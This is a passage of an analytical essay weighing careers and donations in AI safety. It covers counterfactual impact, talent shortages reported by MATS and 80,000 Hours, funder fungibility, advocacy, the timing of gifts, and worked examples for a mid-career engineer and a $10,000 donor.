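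People who already have a valuable skill should usually look for ways to apply it to a pressing problem. A great economist, for example, should use economics to work on the problem instead of retraining as a biologist. But the guide also warns against ruling out big changes too quickly. Neel Nanda was a mathematics undergraduate who expected to go into finance or take a master's degree. After advice from 80,000 Hours and several internships, he joined Google DeepMind, where he now leads a team that studies the inner workings of AI models. His case shows that such a change is possible, but because 80,000 Hours chose it as a success story, it isn't evidence of how often such changes work.

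The guide recommends an excellent opening on a second-tier problem over a mediocre one on a top problem, but it also estimates that work on AI is about 100 times as valuable as work on global health. Taken literally, that estimate means a global health job would have to suit someone about 100 times better to be the better choice. The advice makes more sense if the gap between problems is smaller, or if a mediocre opening is worth almost nothing. Both are plausible, since 80,000 Hours itself distrusts very large differences between problems, and a person who burns out, or who takes a post that an equally good candidate wanted, may add very little.

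### What one hire changes

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if someone acts and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a group that tests AI models has two good applicants for one post. The first would produce ten useful tests a year and the second eight, so hiring the first adds only two tests a year. If the second applicant then joins another group and produces five tests a year that nobody else would have produced, the gain rises to seven. If the first applicant would also have produced three a year by staying in their old job, the gain falls to four. If there had been no second applicant and the post would have stayed empty, the gain would be ten minus three, or seven.

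80,000 Hours used to rely on a simpler version of this argument, that people who do good directly are mostly replaceable. It withdrew that version in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* and apologised for possibly discouraging people from taking valuable jobs. The article argues that people usually can't tell how much to subtract for the good a replacement would have done. The employer might not find anyone else at the same salary, or the top candidate might be much better than the next. The article suggests asking the employer what it would do without you, or concentrating on personal fit, the value of the organisation's work and what the job would teach you.

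Data from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, give some idea of how close the next-best candidate can be to the one chosen. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026. MATS made 126 offers (5.7%) and put 63 more people on a waiting list. MATS (2026) also found that past applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three successive groups. A timed coding test helped predict who got in, but not how mentors rated them.

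Mentors rated only the applicants who were admitted, so these figures probably understate how well applications predict performance across all applicants. They are still informative about people near the cut-off. MATS can't reliably tell whether the last person it admits will do better than the first person on its waiting list, so on average it gains little by admitting one rather than the other. For the same reason, a rejection is only weak evidence that somebody lacks ability.

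### Which roles are short of people

The broadest recent review of hiring is *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post based on three years of public material and some interviews. It estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026, more than the whole field now employs. Many of these fellowships accept under 3% of applicants. The table compares its evidence with that from other sources.

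| Role | Evidence of a shortage | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Senior researchers who can supervise others, and research managers | 23 interviews by MATS, supported by other surveys | Fairly strong |
| Information security staff | Nearly half of AI company posts on 80,000 Hours' job board ask for these skills | Fairly strong, though AI may soon change the work |
| Heads of operations and chiefs of staff | Five interviews and several public complaints from employers | Moderate |
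| Grantmakers | Coefficient Giving often hires fewer than it planned | Moderate, and disputed |
| People with both technical and policy knowledge, and experienced political operators | Mostly unpublished data | Weak |
| Founders and leaders | Anecdotes | Weak |
| Junior technical researchers | None: thousands of people are training | No general shortage |

MATS explains how organisations can be short of staff despite a surplus of juniors. The 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders it interviewed in late 2025 said that a senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, so organisations hire those who need little supervision. The best evidence that a candidate needs little supervision is a recommendation from a trusted colleague who has worked with them. AI tools make the problem worse because juniors often accept badly designed model-written code that experienced engineers would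 spot. The organisations expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

*Talent Constraints* reports a different problem in operations and fieldbuilding, where openings attract hundreds of applicants but almost none meet the employer's expectations. Employers want experienced people who are committed to the cause, but they mostly find committed junior applicants, or senior ones with no background in AI safety. A commenter replied that environmental, labour and religious movements employ tens of thousands of experienced organisers, so AI safety groups may be looking in the wrong places. This is a fair objection. If employers insist on years of experience in a small community, they create part of the shortage themselves, and a qualified outsider can't fix it by applying.

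Pay may also contribute. Technical jobs typically pay more than fieldbuilding, according to the same post, and running an organisation often brings no more reward than doing research in one. A shortage of staff doesn't guarantee that a field is easy to enter. Of the 445 people who chose policy and strategy among their MATS tracks, 17 (3.8%) received an offer, compared with 6.4% for experimental research.

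Applying can take a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on an earlier MATS round, including a three-hour work test, without getting an offer. At a 5.7% success rate, that would be about 390 hours per offer, though most applicants drop out earlier and spend less. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* suggests pricing that time by how unpleasant it is as well as by what the applicant earns. Someone who enjoys applying might put the cost of an hour at £5, so an offer would need to be worth about £1,900 to them, compared with £77,000 for someone who hates it and puts the cost at £200.

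### Safety jobs at AI companies

The best argument for joining a leading AI company is that some safety work happens only there. MATS distinguishes safety research from implementation, which means building a safety improvement into a product without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Its interviewees said that outsiders can't study this work. Companies fill most implementation jobs with engineers they already employ, so someone who wants one may have to take an ordinary engineering job first. Security staff can also reduce risk directly by preventing the theft of models, which a thief could run without the company's safeguards.

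The main argument against doing safety work at an AI company is that it also helps the company. Better safety can make a product easier to sell, and respected safety researchers can make the company look more responsible than it is. Managers decide which results to publish and how much computing power a team gets, and they can close the team altogether, as OpenAI did with its alignment team. Employees who own shares also have a financial reason to think well of their employer.

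People sometimes defend taking a morally questionable job by saying that someone else would take it otherwise. 80,000 Hours once used this as a partial defence of harmful work but now rejects it in most cases. Even if replaceability halves a person's effect, half of a great harm is still serious. Most moral theories that don't judge actions only by their results also forbid harming someone who would have been harmed anyway. The same discount applies to benefits. A safety researcher may say that their company would have grown just as fast without them, but it might also have done the same safety work without them.

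The contest formula roughly implies that, with ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, a new safety researcher does net harm only by speeding up capabilities as much as ten average capabilities researchers would. Three years of capabilities engineering as a way into safety would cancel less than four months of safety work. The company route therefore looks good, but only if the formula is roughly right and the person does move to safety. This makes a job with a clear safety or security task much easier to defend than a general engineering job taken in the hope of transferring to safety.

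### When a large funder would have paid anyway

Donations can be replaceable too. Suppose a research group needs $1 million and Coefficient Giving will cover whatever other donors don't. If someone gives $10,000, Coefficient Giving gives $990,000 and the group's budget stays the same. The donation frees $10,000 for Coefficient Giving's next-best grant. If Coefficient Giving has too few grantmakers to find that grant, the money may go unspent.

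When it isn't certain that the large funder would pay, the value of a gift is:

(1 − p) × v + p × m

Here p is the chance that the large funder would have funded the project without the gift, v is the value of the gift to the project, and m is the value of the same sum spent on the large funder's least valuable grants. Coefficient Giving's own estimate implies that v is typically two to five times m for the projects it recommends to outside donors. If v is three times m, a gift is worth 2.8 times m when p is 10%, but only 1.2 times m when p is 90%.

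A gift can also bring in other money. If a foundation refuses to supply more than half of a group's budget, each outside dollar lets the foundation give another. Muehlhauser wrote in a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that money from other funders is scarcer than Coefficient Giving's, so a small gift may be worth more than its dollar amount to groups that want several funders.

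### Gaps that small donors can fill

The clearest funding gaps are in projects the largest funder can't or won't support, such as political campaigns and research on digital sentience. Individuals can fund both, though gifts to political campaigns aren't tax-deductible in the US.

A gift can be justified because it makes a group more independent, even when a large funder would gladly pay. A group that inspects AI models is more credible if no AI company pays for it. It is also freer to criticise other safety groups if it doesn't depend on the foundation that supports most of them. But $10,000 adds little independence to a group that spends $10 million a year, whereas it would cover a tenth of a $100,000 budget.

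A small donor who knows an applicant well can also decide in a week, so the applicant doesn't have to wait in a foundation's queue. Muehlhauser's team had closed one of its open calls for proposals so that staff could spend more time creating organisations, which left one fewer route for people with unexpected ideas.

Early-stage work suits small donors too, because modest sums buy more there. MATS pays fellows $5,000 a month and gives each $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. At that rate, $10,000 would cover two months' stipend for someone testing an idea, but only about a third of a ten-week MATS fellowship, even excluding housing, meals and travel.

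Large funders sometimes have good reasons to say no. Muehlhauser said he knew things about some groups funded by the Survival and Flourishing Fund that made him pessimistic about them. He also noted that a group may look short of money because news of a large grant hasn't spread. Before filling a gap, a donor should ask the group whether it has applied elsewhere, what answer it got, and what it would cut without the gift.

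### Advocacy and the concentration of power

Dickens prefers policy advocacy to technical research mainly because advocacy gets so little money. According to Rethink Priorities' summary of his report, getting governments and companies to adopt safety ideas receives under a tenth as much money as research. That is only a quick estimate, but headcounts show a similar gap. The 56 American advocates in one count equal about 7% of the combined number of American governance researchers (200) and technical researchers worldwide (600), although including advocates from other countries would raise that share.

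His case depends partly on timing. The summary says that much current safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away, and cites forecasts of a 25% to 75% chance that it arrives within 5 to 10 years. Research also reduces risk only if somebody acts on it, so another report does little good when nobody has time to explain the existing ones to legislators. Two of the four projects he recommends most are talking to policymakers about existential risk and drafting laws to reduce it.

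Some people object that regulation would delay the benefits of AI, such as new medicines. Dickens replies that a few decades' delay matters little compared with the risk of extinction. That holds if future generations count heavily, as he says, but a donor who cares mainly about people alive today might disagree. Others argue that AI could prevent other catastrophes. He answers that people in the field widely consider the existential risk from AI to be 10 to 100 times as great as all other existential risks combined. This is too strong as a general claim, since Toby Ord estimates that the risk from AI is only about three times that from engineered pandemics.

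Another objection is that governments won't pass strong laws. Dickens responds that SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, passed the legislature and failed only because of a veto. He also thinks advocacy could backfire, and calls this a real concern, though he worries about it somewhat less than many people do. He thinks telling people how important AI is has encouraged some of them to build it. His own review found that peaceful protests tend to increase public support, and he infers that milder advocacy is unlikely to do harm, though he has no direct evidence for this. He admits that people he respects disagree, for reasons he doesn't understand.

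Dickens wrote the report in three months and had no background in policy, so it isn't enough to decide how to divide a large budget. But it makes a decent case for a small donor to consider advocacy first, especially since legal limits on the largest funder leave gaps there.

Even fewer people work on preventing the use of AI to concentrate power. 80,000 Hours puts the number in the tens but gives no usable source. Its footnote describes a graph of historical incomes, apparently by mistake. If the true number is 50, and the problem is as large and tractable as alignment and control, an extra person does about 20 times as much good there as among the 1,000 people working on alignment and control. A field of 50 people also has few vacancies and few groups to fund, so it better suits people who can plan their own work than those who need a supervisor. Donors may have to find a person to fund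 before they can find an organisation.

### Giving now or later

Some of the wealth expected from Anthropic could arrive from spring 2027, which is a reason to give soon. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar does less good as total funding grows. If safety funding doubles in the next year, a dollar given then will do half as much good as a dollar given now, or about 54% as much if it is invested at 7% in the meantime.

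However, the new money may not arrive. Suppose a fall in share prices would cut safety funding by 30%. A dollar saved until then, with the same 7% return, would do about one and a half times as much good as a dollar given now. A donor who considers only these two outcomes, the new money arriving or the fall, would need to put the chance of the fall above about 47% to prefer waiting. A lower probability would justify keeping a small reserve, because the reserve protects good groups from sudden closure.

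The calculation uses the field's total funding, so it's a poor guide to areas that the new donors may ignore. If they avoid campaigns against AI companies, funding for those campaigns may stay flat while the total doubles, and a donor to those campaigns would lose much less by waiting a year. Waiting also lets a donor see what the new donors don't fund. But a young organisation that gets $10,000 now may be ready to use a much larger grant in 2027, and later donors can't fund an organisation that nobody has started. Unless a donor expects to learn something specific by waiting, giving most of the money now seems better.

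### Who pays the advisers

Many of the people who recommend AI safety work get money from its largest funder, Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours gets most of its funds from Coefficient Giving. MATS says in its hiring report that it couldn't run its upcoming programmes without donations from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview. *Talent Constraints* warns that it relies heavily on posts by MATS and by Coefficient Giving's grantmakers.

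Because of these ties, agreement among the advisers isn't independent evidence. If three groups with the same funder all report a shortage of people, their reports together count as somewhat more than one opinion but much less than three. The ties don't show that the advice is wrong, though. A foundation naturally supports groups that already share its views, and 80,000 Hours was writing about AI risk by 2016, when the whole field spent under $7 million.

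It helps to consider each adviser's interests. MATS benefits when people believe the field needs more training programmes, so its finding that employers want fewer juniors deserves extra weight. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) describes a survey that Barnes and Todd ran for 80,000 Hours. The 38 leaders they surveyed are well placed to know what they need. But when thousands of people prepare for jobs that don't exist, the harm falls on rejected applicants rather than on these leaders, so the applicants' accounts are also worth seeking out.

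### An engineer in mid-career

A hypothetical 40-year-old software engineer has worked in security for ten years, earns $300,000 a year and could donate $60,000 of it. A nonprofit that tests AI models offers her a security post, where she would do as much good as an average safety worker. The runner-up would do 80% as much good in that post, or 50% as much in another safety job. The table expresses the gain as a number of average safety workers and deducts 0.24 of a worker, equivalent to $300,000, whenever the field has to employ one more person.

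| What happens if she turns the post down | Gain if she takes it |
|---|---|
| The post stays empty | 0.76 |
| The runner-up takes it instead of another safety job | 0.46 |
| The runner-up takes it instead of leaving the field | 0.20 |
| An equally good runner-up takes it instead of leaving the field | 0 |

By the exchange rate at the start of this section, her $60,000 is worth about 0.05 of a worker, or 0.09 if half of this year's grants pay for later work. She should take the job in the first three cases and keep donating in the last. In the third case, she would have to give about $250,000 a year before keeping her current job was better. The most important thing for her to ask the employer is therefore whether it has another candidate who is nearly as good.

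Without an offer, the choice is harder. A ten-week fellowship would cost her about $58,000 in lost salary and pay her about $11,500, so the net cost is close to a year's donations. She probably doesn't need a fellowship, because employers want experienced people who can work without much supervision. In a May 2026 podcast episode, 80,000 Hours notes that a new graduate and a senior official have very different leverage, and that the right timing depends on career stage as well as the urgency of the risk. She could use her skills now, while a 22-year-old might do better to spend some years building them. She should still keep her job while she applies.

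A different offer could also change the answer. 80,000 Hours says that pandemic prevention most needs people skilled in engineering and in building organisations, for instance to run systems that look for new viruses in waste water. It ranks engineered pandemics almost level with the top AI risks, so by that ranking a leading role there would be better than an ordinary one in AI safety. If she puts the risk from AI at 0.38% instead of 3%, the case for pandemic work is even stronger.

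### A donor with $10,000

Suppose a donor is choosing between two AI safety groups, an established testing organisation and a new advocacy group. A gift to the testing organisation would be three times as valuable as a large funder's marginal spending, but there is a 90% chance that the large funder would have paid anyway. A gift to the advocacy group would be only twice as valuable, but that chance is 10%. Once the formula above accounts for these chances, the gifts are worth 1.2 and 1.9 times the funder's marginal spending, respectively.

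The donor also wants to compare them with malaria nets, which save a life for every $3,000 spent. The table uses the earlier assumption that $1 billion of a large funder's marginal spending would remove a thousandth of the risk of extinction. A value of 1 means the gift saves as many lives as the same money spent on nets would.

| Gift | Risk of 0.38% | Risk of 3% | Risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
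| Established testing organisation | 0.11 | 0.86 | 2.9 |
| New advocacy group | 0.17 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| The same group, if there is an even chance that it is worthless | 0.09 | 0.71 | 2.4 |

At a risk of 0.38%, the donor should buy nets, because both groups are worse. At 3%, the new group is better than nets and the established one is slightly worse. At 10%, both groups are better than nets.

The bottom row covers the case where a larger funder may have had a good reason to turn the advocacy group down. If there is an even chance that the group is worthless, it ranks below the testing organisation at every level of risk. The donor can ignore that row if the funder said no only because the law prevents it from paying for campaigns. If the funder said no after looking carefully at the group's leaders, the donor should find out what it learned before sending the money.
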